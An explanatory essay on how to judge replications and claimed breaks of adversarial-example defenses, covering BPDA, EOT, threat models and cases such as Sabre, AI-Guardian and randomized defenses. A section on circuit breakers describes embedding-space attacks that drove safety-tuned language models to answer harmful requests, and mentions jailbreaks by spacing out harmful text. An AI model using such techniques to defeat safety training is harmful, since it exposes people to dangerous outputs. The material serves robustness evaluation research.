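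In the replications, more of the fertile women without partners had seen those two albums (92 of 154) than of the fertile women with partners (43 of 104). This is a confound, a second difference between groups that is mixed up with the one being studied. It raised the ratings of single men more among the fertile women without partners, which masked the original pattern. When Bressan adjusted for the album, the effect among women with partners was significant in the replication data too (p = 0.002).

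Ruben Arslan, who reviewed Bressan's paper, objected that she had recovered the original result only by making two plausible decisions after seeing the data. She answered that adjusting for the album was enough to recover the main finding, and that she had labeled her other adjustment, for how confident women felt with men, as exploratory. Her case for the first adjustment is good, because anyone can count the imbalance in the data and she applied the same adjustment to her original data. But the original study had also claimed that the effect was specific to women with partners, and the difference between women with and without partners was still not significant after the first adjustment (p = 0.170) and became significant only with the second.

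It is also not very surprising that a reanalysis changes the verdict. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that another part of SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. About a quarter of their analyses led to a different conclusion from the original paper's, though none of these analysts had a finding of their own to defend. Bressan's reanalysis is a good reason to record this replication as inconclusive. Confirming her finding would take a new study that distributes the albums evenly from the start.

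### The experimenter's regress

Arguments over whether a replication was competent can become circular. People naturally check an experiment by whether it gets the right result, but when the effect is in dispute, nobody knows what the right result is. Believers then blame the failure on the replicators' mistakes, while skeptics see it as a sign that the replication was done correctly. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem, which he called the experimenter's regress, in his work on early searches for gravitational waves. (The more general objection about background assumptions, mentioned earlier with Popper, goes back to the philosopher Pierre Duhem.) Machine learning researchers can face the same problem when they retrain a published model and get a worse one.

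One way to weigh a failed replication is to check its experiment against a result that nobody disputes. Bressan describes a replication about racial stereotypes that used a well-established task, in which people glimpse a face and then classify an object as a gun or a tool. Participants normally recognize guns more readily than tools after seeing a Black face. This pattern was missing in the replication, so the task was not measuring what it should, whether or not the disputed finding is true. In another study, participants wrote about a personal strength to bolster self-confidence. The median essay was 112 words in the original and 29 in the online replication, which suggests that most online participants rushed through it.

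Collins did not think that such checks settle the matter. Physicists calibrated their gravitational-wave detectors with artificial pulses, but this assumed that a real wave would affect the detector in the same way. Similarly, a task that picks up a familiar effect might still miss the disputed one. Both sides can still agree on the checks before the data come in, and there is then less reason to doubt the method of a replication that passes them.

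### Successful replications can mislead too

The Open Science Collaboration's database lists a replication of a mental arithmetic study as a success because it reproduced a significant statistical interaction. Bressan notes, however, that the pattern behind the interaction was different. In the original study, practicing multiplication also improved people's factoring, and vice versa. In the replication, people improved only at the skill they had practiced, so it did not reproduce the transfer between skills, which was the finding that mattered.

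Even when a replication finds the same pattern as the original, both studies may share a flaw. As Tyner and colleagues point out, a confound or a faulty measure can make a result replicate reliably while its interpretation is wrong. In the study with the essays about personal strengths, people who wrote them were less hostile to a person who had refused to go along with something wrong. The comparison group had listed what they ate in the past day. The paper's conclusion was that self-confidence makes such rebels less threatening. But writing about a strength might simply put people in a better mood, and people in a good mood might be kinder to everyone. If so, any number of laboratories could repeat the essay and the food list and get the same difference, and the self-confidence explanation would still be wrong.

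## Checking a reported break

A reported break can also be wrong, because attack programs can have bugs. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers from many layers of a network. Four researchers, including Carlini, soon reported an attack that cut its accuracy almost to zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own program and got inconsistent results. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and that each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's picture instead of the original. The total change had reached about 30.5/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 after 20, which is more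 than enough to turn every picture into the same grey square.

The attackers admitted the mistake and published a correction with three researchers who had attacked the defense separately. In the correction, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), they kept every change within 8/255 and still reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used only 100 test pictures from each collection, but the drops are far too large to be sampling error, so the defense was weak even though the first attack had not shown it.

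### Five checks

Someone who receives an altered picture and the claim that it breaks a defense can check five things, in this order:

1. The model classifies the original picture correctly. If it doesn't, the altered picture adds nothing, because robust accuracy already counts that picture as an error. (Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example has to start from a correctly classified picture.)
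2. The change stays within the limit. Anyone can subtract the original test picture from the altered one and look for the largest difference. Even saving the picture can cause a violation: a limit of 0.3 equals 76.5 steps on the 255-step scale of ordinary image files, so a program that rounds up to 77 puts the pixel slightly over.
3. The attacked system is the one the paper describes.
4. A person would still give the altered picture its original label.
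5. A second party can run the defense on the altered picture and get the same wrong answer.

A computer can do most of this, but whether the system is the right one and whether the label still fits take judgment. (So can the question of whether the threat model allowed that kind of attack at all.)

Zhang and colleagues, for example, attacked a weaker version of the defense than the one for which its designers had claimed 72% on CIFAR-10. The designers had not released their larger models or the code for training them, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the official code. It scored 62% under AutoAttack before they applied their own attack. Fort tested a larger version himself and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The corrected attack shows that the released version is not robust. It also gives good reason to doubt the higher figures, but someone would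 have to attack the larger models to find out how far their accuracy falls.

The human label is harder to settle. Fort disputes the assumption behind benchmarks that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. At a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two pictures that his own attack had altered within that limit, along with a short list of possible labels. The model had labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and the audience mostly made the same mistakes. Fort suggests that researchers should reconsider counting such cases as failures of the model. They do count under the definition of robust accuracy given earlier, because the correct label is that of the original picture, but they are weak evidence that the model classifies pictures differently from people.

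Two pictures chosen by the defense's designer cannot show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial examples resembled the wrong class, while others did not seem to resemble anything. A better test would be to show altered and unaltered pictures to people who don't know which are which.

The last check needs more than the critic's attack program, because rerunning it would repeat the critic's bugs. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished pictures to disk and test them with a separate script that loads the original defense and data. Carlini and colleagues ask defense authors to supply a simple command that runs the complete defense on any picture.

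### Warning signs in the Sabre paper

Sometimes a reader can tell from a paper's own figures that a break is likely. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters noise out of a picture before the model classifies it. This is the IEEE S&P 2024 paper mentioned earlier, whose claim of more than 60% accuracy at a limit of 0.5 per pixel was impossible. Carlini points out that the paper also reported 83% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 94% on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a competent attack cannot make a model more accurate.

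The authors replied that their defense had removed noise from the inputs, which raised its accuracy. Carlini answered that, in that case, an attack that did nothing would have been stronger than the attacks in the paper, because it would have caused errors on 17% of pictures, while the paper's attack caused them on 6%.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs of this kind. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do better than one who can't. Raising the limit should produce more errors until the attack succeeds on every picture. If a paper's results violate any of these expectations, its attacks probably searched in the wrong directions. That is a reason to distrust the robustness figure, but someone still has to find the adversarial examples to break the claim.

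### Hidden gradients and BPDA

Most attacks use the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as a pixel gets brighter, to decide whether to brighten or darken that pixel. A defense can hide the gradient by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before the model sees the picture. If the attacker brightens a pixel from 0.45 to 0.46, it still rounds to 0, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixel. But at any value above 0.5 the pixel becomes 1, and the model may well give a different answer. The adversarial example still exists, but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find it. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient.

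Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from the picture to the label, and the gradient in a backward pass, from the label to the picture. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass, so the attack still faces the real defense. In the backward pass, the attacker pretends that the rounding did nothing. Write g for the step that processes the picture, f for the classifier and x̂ for the current picture. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats the slope of g as 1, which gives

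$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker processes the picture, finds the direction that would push the classifier alone towards an error, and moves the unprocessed picture that way. If a brighter pixel makes the classifier more likely to err, the attacker raises the pixel from 0.45, and within a few steps it passes 0.5 and flips. Each direction is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the awkward step in both passes. This failed against one defense and was many times less effective against another, because the attack was then optimized against a different model.

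BPDA helps when the true gradient is useless, but it can replace a good gradient with a worse one and weaken the attack.

### Four breaks of Sabre

Sabre's evaluation code wrongly applied BPDA to the filtering step, whose own gradient was usable. Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA. His paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), reports that the attack then reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

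When Carlini told the authors, they replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they released a new version that included a rounding step the paper had never mentioned. They said they had left such details out because a conference paper has limited space and the details were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the paper should have described the step if the defense needs it, and that the original defense should have survived without the step if it doesn't. The new evaluation also made the opposite error from the old one, because it did not apply BPDA to the rounding, where the attack needed it. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the revised defense.

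The authors then said that the revision needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks asking for code or a description of the adjustment, and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but received neither the code nor a description. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. About three weeks later, the authors released a second revision that changed about 300 lines of code. The paper did not document this revision either. Carlini broke it after disabling one line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* also records a third revision and a fourth break. Carlini sent the authors the list of adversarial examples for the fourth break, but they would not verify it.

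If someone refuses to verify a list of pictures, the break may still be real, but somebody else has to do the fifth check. Outsiders can do it if they have the pictures and the code.

### The paper, the code and the idea

The first break refuted the paper's accuracy figures, at least as claims about the released code. The figure of 60% at a limit of 0.5 was wrong whichever system it came from, but the authors could still say that the other figures belonged to a more complete system. Carlini and colleagues had anticipated this problem in their 2019 advice, where they ask authors to release the same model that they evaluated. They also suggest treating the source code as the definitive reference for a defense, since a short paper may not specify every detail.

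The later breaks refuted the revised code. They were not further refutations of the paper, because the paper did not contain the revisions. But they did remove the authors' best explanation of the first break, which was that the missing parts would have stopped it. (Whether a theory's defenders may keep repairing it in this way is an old question in the philosophy of science.)

After the four breaks, Sabre's results are no longer a reason to believe that filtering out noise can make a classifier robust, though none of the breaks proves that it never can.

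An attack can also be stronger evidence against the idea behind a defense than against the program that implements it. One of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined uses an image-generating network to redraw each digit before the model classifies it. They concluded that this principle gives 0% robust accuracy, because adversarial examples exist even among the images that a perfect generator could draw. The theoretically best attack failed because the actual generator was imperfect, and their practical attack left the defense with 55% accuracy. That accuracy was partly due to the generator's flaws, so it is weak evidence for the principle.

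### How far to trust a reported break

Suppose that critics who study a weak defense report a break half the time, and that critics who study a defense as robust as claimed report a false one 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a reported break is then

$$\frac{P(\text{reported break} \mid \text{claim false})}{P(\text{reported break} \mid \text{claim true})} = \frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50.$$

A failed replication with the conventional power of 0.8 has a ratio of only 4.9. The two rates used for breaks are guesses, and the true rate of false breaks surely depends on who is attacking and how carefully they check. If that rate were 5%, the ratio for a break would be 10.

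An independent rerun raises the ratio by screening out false breaks. The table assumes that every real break passes the rerun and that the reader was 90% sure of the defense beforehand. The shares of false breaks that pass are invented.

| What the second party does | False breaks that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 50 | 15% |
| Reruns the critic's attack program | 90% | 56 | 14% |
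| Tests the saved pictures with a separate script | 5% | 1,000 | 1% |

Rerunning the critic's program barely helps because it will repeat most of the program's mistakes. A separate script for testing the saved images would have caught the error in the first attack on "ensemble everything everywhere", because it would have measured how much each image had changed from the original.

The doubt that remains after a reported break is whether the attack was implemented correctly, and a larger sample does not settle that. More participants help when a psychology study is too small, but more adversarial examples from a faulty attack program may all have the same fault. The first attack on Fort's defense produced errors on nearly every test picture, which made the result look more convincing without making it more valid.

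The doubt is also easier to remove in machine learning than in psychology. Psychologists who suspect that an unnoticed condition spoiled a replication usually have to run another study to find out. Fort found the bug by measuring the altered pictures and reading the code.

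## Deciding whether the attack was allowed

Designers of a defense sometimes accept that an attack fools their model but deny that it refutes their claims, and they may be right. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that is claimed to withstand changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5. (The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it depends on every pixel, whereas the limit used so far depends only on the pixel that changes most.) They write that a critic who fools this defense by changing each pixel by less than 0.1 has shown something useful, but that this "is not a break of the defense", because its designers never claimed it would withstand such attacks.

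The critic may still have broken the defense if the pictures also meet the L2 limit, which anyone can check. Changing all n pixels by ε gives an L2 norm of ε√n. A digit picture has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a norm of 2.8, which is over the limit, while changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a norm of 1.4, which is within it.

### What the two sides can disagree about

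Few disputes can be settled this easily with arithmetic. The table groups disputes by what is contested, with an invented example of a designer's reply to a break.

| What is contested | The designer's reply | What the claim should have stated |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge | "Nobody outside the company could know that." | Which parts are secret |
| Access to the model's internals | "Users can only send it text." | Whether the attacker can read or alter anything inside the model |
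| Queries and computing budget | "We would have blocked them long before that." | How many queries and how much computation the attacker gets |
| Size or kind of change | "That picture has changed too much." | The limit and how to measure it |
| What counts as success | "Anyone would have made that mistake." | Which errors count, and within how many attempts |

Fort's objection that his lecture audience misread the same pictures as the model belongs in the bottom row.

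### Go by the threat model written before the attack

A reader should judge such a dispute by comparing the attack with the threat model that the authors published before it. The attack refutes the claim only if it stays within that threat model, however alarming the result. If it does, the claim is refuted even if the authors later say they had a weaker attacker in mind. Authors who respond to a break by narrowing the threat model are making a new, smaller claim, and the old one is still refuted.

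Suppose a paper claims that a classifier withstands any attacker who stays within 0.3 per pixel, and a critic breaks it using a million queries. The authors reply that their website would block anyone after 1,000 queries. That may be true, and a classifier that withstands 1,000 queries may be worth having, but it is not what they claimed. Write A for the set of attacks that a threat model allows, A′ for a narrower set, and R for robust accuracy under the worst attack in the set. Then

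$$A' \subseteq A \quad \Rightarrow \quad R(A') \ge R(A).$$

Narrowing the set of allowed attacks can only raise a model's robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. If no attacks are allowed, robust accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so authors can nearly always find a narrower claim that is still true after a break.

The new claim needs its own test, because the critic who used a million queries had no reason to use fewer and might have succeeded with 900 if the paper had set a limit.

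A claim can also survive under this rule but be worth very little, for example if it covers only attackers who do not know the defense exists. Carlini and David Wagner assumed such attackers in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against them. They now discourage other researchers from citing the paper to justify the assumption.

### AI-Guardian and the secret on the server

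AI-Guardian is the defense from IEEE S&P 2023 mentioned earlier, which supposedly withstood changes larger than the whole range of pixel values. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *AI-Guardian*, report that it cut the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%. It depends on a secret with three parts. The designers choose a pattern Z, a mask M of ones and zeros that determines which pixels to keep and which to overwrite with the pattern, and a reshuffling P of the labels. They train a network f to give the correct label for an ordinary picture and the reshuffled label for a picture with the pattern on it. The server then adds the pattern to every picture it receives and translates the network's answer back:

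$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M) \cdot Z, \qquad g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

If the reshuffling turns 7 into 2, the network labels a 7 with the pattern on it as a 2, which the server converts back to a 7. An attacker who has the network but not the secret can find changes that fool the network on plain pictures, but those changes are supposed to stop working once the server adds the pattern.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) reports that under the defense's threat model, the attacker had the network f and could send pictures to the server and read its score for each label, but did not know the secret. The designers argued that "attackers need to hack the server to obtain it". Carlini worked out the secret from the access they had granted. If he had assumed that the attacker knew it, the designers could have replied that his attack was not allowed.

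He found the mask by sending the server an all-black digit picture and then 784 others, each with a single white pixel. If the white pixel made no difference to the scores, the server must be overwriting it. He found the reshuffling using only the network. For every pair of digits, he searched for ten steps for a change that turned pictures of one into the other. The easiest digit to turn a 7 into is the one it is secretly paired with, because the designers had trained the network to switch to that label when the pattern appears. He then searched for a pattern that would reproduce the scores the server had already given him. He tested each stage on 100 models he had trained himself, and it recovered that part of the secret perfectly every time.

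An ordinary attack worked once Carlini knew the secret. Changing each pixel by at most 0.25, he reduced the accuracy of the designers' own models to 0% and made them give the wrong label he chose 92% of the time. The designers acknowledged that the attack works.

The AI-Guardian poster lists as a limitation that "Backdoor triggers should be kept securely" (the trigger is the defense's secret pattern). This condition doesn't exclude Carlini's attack, because nobody had leaked the trigger or broken into the server. The poster also notes that existing methods for recovering triggers had failed, but those methods were not designed for this defense. Under a stricter test that Carlini and colleagues had already suggested in 2019, a defense may depend on a secret if its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot extract it with queries. AI-Guardian's secret failed the second condition.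 It may not have met the first either, because the designers never defined the range of possible patterns and only advised users to try different ones.

The case also shows that a query limit set after a break may be worth little. An early version of Carlini's attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, but the published version needs about 785. He also had a less effective version that used none.

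### Circuit breakers and inputs that nobody can type

A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone typing a message can produce only embeddings that correspond to actual text, but someone with a copy of the model can set the numbers directly, including to values that no text would produce. They can also adjust the numbers step by step, as an attacker adjusts pixels in an image.

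Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*, proposed a defense that they later renamed circuit breakers. They retrain a language model so that its internal activity during a harmful answer becomes as unlike the original model's as possible, which is meant to derail the answer before the model completes it. Attacks on the embeddings got the defended Mistral 7B to comply with 15.7% of harmful requests and the defended Llama 3 8B to comply with 9.6%, compared with 92.1% and 80.4% without the defense. The paper includes these attacks among those the defense withstands and says they represent worst-case assumptions about the attacker, but the caption to its results calls the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs".

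A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the embedding attack. They changed how it chose each step. They started it from a sentence asking the model to follow instructions instead of from a row of x's, because the model had tended to keep producing x's. They also let the model answer every five steps, 20 times per request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

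| Attack on the embeddings | Success on Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Success on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| With new steps and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| With 20 answers per request as well | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes, shown in the middle row, require nothing extra from the attacker and are enough to refute the published figures. That refutation holds even if someone objects that the 20 answers in the bottom row are too many. Another program judged whether the answers were harmful. When Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand, they found that it had missed harmful answers more often than it had flagged harmless ones.

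The phrase "unrealistically strong" doesn't put the attack outside the claim either. Zou and colleagues used the phrase before the attack, so it didn't narrow the claim after the fact. But they also reported figures for this kind of attack as evidence that the defense is robust. If a failed attack counts in favor of a claim, a better attack that succeeds has to count against it.

The caveat limits how much the break matters. Schwinn and Geisler agree that embedding attacks are unrealistically strong for testing closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers, and say the attacks are mainly relevant to models anyone can download. The embedding attack also does not refute the separate claim that attacks using ordinary text succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests to the defended Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other testers got past the defense with handwritten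 prompts, for example by putting spaces in the harmful text, but give no success rates. Such prompts would be a more serious problem for the defense because anyone can type them.

### Models that the attacker can retrain

Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it, and some researchers have tried to build models that stay safe even then. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that retraining gives the attacker strictly more power than in the classic problem, where the attacker could change only the input. Nobody would have let an attacker retrain an image classifier, because the attacker could simply train it to give wrong answers. The threat makes more sense for a language model, because the attacker wants dangerous information and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

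The dispute here is likely to be about the attacker's budget. An attacker with unlimited data and computing power could retrain the model from scratch, so a claim that a model withstands retraining has to state how much. If the designers claim that their model withstands 1,000 training steps, a critic who needs 5,000 steps has not refuted them, but one who succeeds within 1,000 by making each step larger has, unless the designers also fixed the step size. Retraining involves many choices of this kind, and Rando and colleagues warn that the additional settings leave more room for error in an evaluation. They report that attackers have already broken many defenses against retraining by changing the input and the model together.

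### Pictures that nobody can patch

Sometimes the two sides disagree about when the attack has to happen. Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago, lets artists add subtle noise to their pictures before putting them online, so that a model trained on the pictures will turn out badly. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, says that he and others found simple ways to remove the noise. (His account is one side of a bitter argument. He wrote it in reply to critical messages that Zhao had posted about him.)

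Carlini concedes that a new version of the tool might stop the attack, but adds, "You can't patch the images that have already been released." The owner of a faulty website can fix it for every user at once, but an artist can't change copies of a picture that people have already downloaded. Anyone can keep a copy until somebody finds an attack. Carlini therefore saw no point in waiting for a fix before he published, though he did send Zhao's group a draft to check for errors.

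If the makers of an image-protection tool promised only that it would withstand attacks known at release, a later attack would not refute their claim, but that promise would do little for an artist whose pictures stay online for years. A second version of the tool is therefore a new claim that covers only pictures published with that version.

### When the threat model is too vague

The rule can't settle a case if nobody wrote down what the attacker may do. Suppose a company says its language model does not produce harmful text. A critic asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence, and it does. Taken literally, the company's claim is false. The company replies that this obviously wasn't what it meant, and most people would probably agree, but nothing it published excludes the trick. Rando and colleagues use this kind of prompt as an example of an attack that reveals no meaningful new weakness,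 and they note that there is no general standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

The attacks that the designers tested can help a little, because a claim has to cover at least the attacks offered as evidence for it. For any other attack, the reader can only conclude that the claim was too vague to test. Such an attack does not refute the claim, but the designers should get no credit for avoiding refutation this way.

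Image classifiers have had the same problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes papers that proposed detectors for adversarial examples without making clear whether the attacker or the designer moves first. The designer can train a detector on the attack's output if the attacker has to commit to a method first, but otherwise the attacker can study the detector and design an attack to get around it. Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors in 2017 by moving second. This showed that the detectors could not anticipate new attacks, but left open whether they would help a defender who can keep updating them, as spam filter operators do. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have avoided this round of claims and refutations.

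### Clear limits and unrealistic attackers

A threat model can also be clear but describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty papers with essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it only within a small fixed limit. Many of these papers presented the problem as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and did not find a convincing one. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video to evade automatic detection, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

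They also tested the best digit classifier of the time, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. One attack left the digit and the pixels close to it alone but changed the rest of the background without limit. People could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model, and half the time it found an error within about six tries. Neither attack broke the defense, because both ignored its limit. But someone who needs a classifier to read digits on defaced forms should give these results more weight than the classifier's accuracy within that limit.

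An even simpler attack, which they call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much weight to give this. He argued that it also matters whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them reliably, and that designers should consider how often an attacker will actually be present. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a and raises it under attack by b, and attackers supply a share p of the inputs. The defense improves overall accuracy if

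$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In one comparison in the paper, a defense was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By this formula, it gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost on ordinary pictures. A stronger attack would reduce that gain, so attackers would have to be present more often for the defense to be worth using.

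A narrow limit is useful mainly because a program can count the errors without a person judging what each altered picture shows. Gilmer and colleagues had to invent a definition of "background" that works only for digits in order to change backgrounds freely. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to harder ones. This had not happened by 2018, because the best defenses were essentially trained to do well within the limit and did not seem to help against other kinds of attack. Rando and colleagues nevertheless argue that progress on language models is so hard to measure partly because there is no comparable limit.

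A threat model can be narrow and still describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that D. Sculley and two colleagues designed to catch deliberately misspelled words. Spammers could still get past it in other ways, but they were using misspellings at the time.

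## Judging breaks of randomized defenses

When a defense is randomized, its threat model also has to state how many times an attacker may submit the same picture. If the defense crops each picture at random before classifying it, for example, an altered 7 may be classified as a 0 on one run and as a 7 on the next. Two people can then test the same saved picture and get different answers without either making a mistake. The critic therefore has to estimate an error rate from a sample of runs, which isn't necessary with a deterministic model.

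### Per run, by majority vote, or within several tries

Let p be the probability that a single run misclassifies a certain altered picture. The attack's per-run success rate is simply p. Some defenses run each picture n times and return the most common answer, so the attack succeeds only if it wins the majority vote. An attacker who may submit the picture k times, on the other hand, might need just one error. If the runs are independent, n is odd and the wrong runs all agree on the same wrong label, the chances are

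$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}, \qquad P(\text{an error within } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Error rate per run | Majority of 5 runs wrong | At least one error in 5 tries | At least one error in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The first row supports opposite verdicts on the same picture. A designer who uses a five-run vote can call the attack a failure, because it succeeds less than 1% of the time. An attacker who gets 20 tries against single runs will succeed 88% of the time. (The attacker can also retry the vote, and 20 tries at that succeed about 16% of the time.)

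How to judge a break of a randomized defense depends on how people will use the defense. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out that a login system can block somebody after ten attempts, but a spammer can resend a message as often as they like. Repeating a request to a language model likewise gives someone more chances to succeed.

The formula for k tries requires the error rate for a single picture and can give a wrong result when applied to an average over many pictures. Suppose an attack always fools the defense on 10 pictures out of 100 and never on the other 90. It succeeds on 10% of all runs, but five tries per picture still fool the defense on only 10% of the pictures. The 41% in the table is correct if every picture has the same 10% error rate, and it is the most that five tries can achieve when the average is 10%. A critic should therefore publish the number of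 errors for each picture.

Retrying also produces errors without any attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that a randomized defense can misclassify pictures it usually gets right. If a defense gets an ordinary picture wrong on 1% of runs, submitting that picture 20 times gives an 18% chance of at least one error. A critic who counts any error within 20 tries on an altered picture should do the same for unaltered pictures.

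### No success in 300 runs

Suppose a critic runs an altered picture through the defense 300 times and the defense is right every time. The error rate could still be about 1%, because a picture with that rate would get through 300 runs without an error 4.9% of the time. In general, after n runs without an error, the 95% upper bound on p is

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker allowed to submit the picture 300 times would have about a 95% chance of success. The critic needs about 3,000 runs to lower the bound to 0.1%. The bound also applies only to that altered picture, and the attacker may find another that works much more often.

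### Attacking the average

The attacks on image classifiers described so far use the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. With a randomized defense, the gradient differs on every run. If the defense crops each image at random, for example, an attacker who calculates the gradient for one crop may produce an image that fools the model only when the defense uses that crop.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with expectation over transformation, or EOT, which attacks the average over the defense's random choices. Write t for a random transformation, T for the distribution from which the defense draws it, and L for the loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the average loss as high as possible:

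$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[ L\big(f(t(x+\delta)), y\big) \right].$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

$$\nabla_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[ L\big(f(t(x+\delta)), y\big) \right] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta L\big(f(t_i(x+\delta)), y\big).$$

The attacker takes a small step in that direction, makes k new draws, and repeats. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its random choices, but not which choices it will make when they submit the finished picture.

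Three of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined show how much an attack's success depends on how it handles randomness. One defense resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of size and border combinations, and left 32.8% accuracy on pictures that the model had classified correctly before the attack. They had dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT) needs to sample only a few combinations at each step, and it reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

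Athalye and colleagues counted a picture as a success in that test only if the defense got it wrong ten times out of ten. If the defense's error rate on a picture were below 74%, it would make ten errors in a row less than 5% of the time, so a picture that passes would very probably also fool a majority vote over repeated runs. The break therefore holds whether success is judged by a single run, a majority vote, or at least one error in several tries.

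Another of the nine defenses switched off some of the network's internal units at random. Its designers had tested it with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten random draws and reduced its accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031. Accuracy was just under 10% if they counted an attack as successful only when the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

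A third defense rebuilt pictures from randomly chosen patches. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy and considered it crucial that the attacker could not see the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% without seeing those choices, by combining EOT with BPDA.

### Random transformations after EOT

An attack that uses EOT can still be weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) re-examined BaRT, a 2019 defense that applies a random series of changes to each picture, such as blurring, cropping and altering the colors. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, using a small neural network to imitate each transformation in the backward pass. The imitations were poor because each pixel in a network's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping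 can move a picture's contents much further.

Sitawarin and colleagues built their own copy of BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 52.32% under attack with BPDA, but fell to 25.24% when they used the exact gradient wherever one existed. BaRT's designers had used BPDA in their own evaluation, which probably made the defense look much more robust than it was. The result doesn't directly refute their published figures, because they helped with details of the copy but could not release their code or trained model.

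They then built the most robust defense of this type that they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.79% under a standard EOT attack and 6.34% under their improved attack. Part of the improvement came from averaging the model's scores over the random draws before calculating the loss. This matches the defense, which averages its scores before deciding, and it also made the gradient less noisy.

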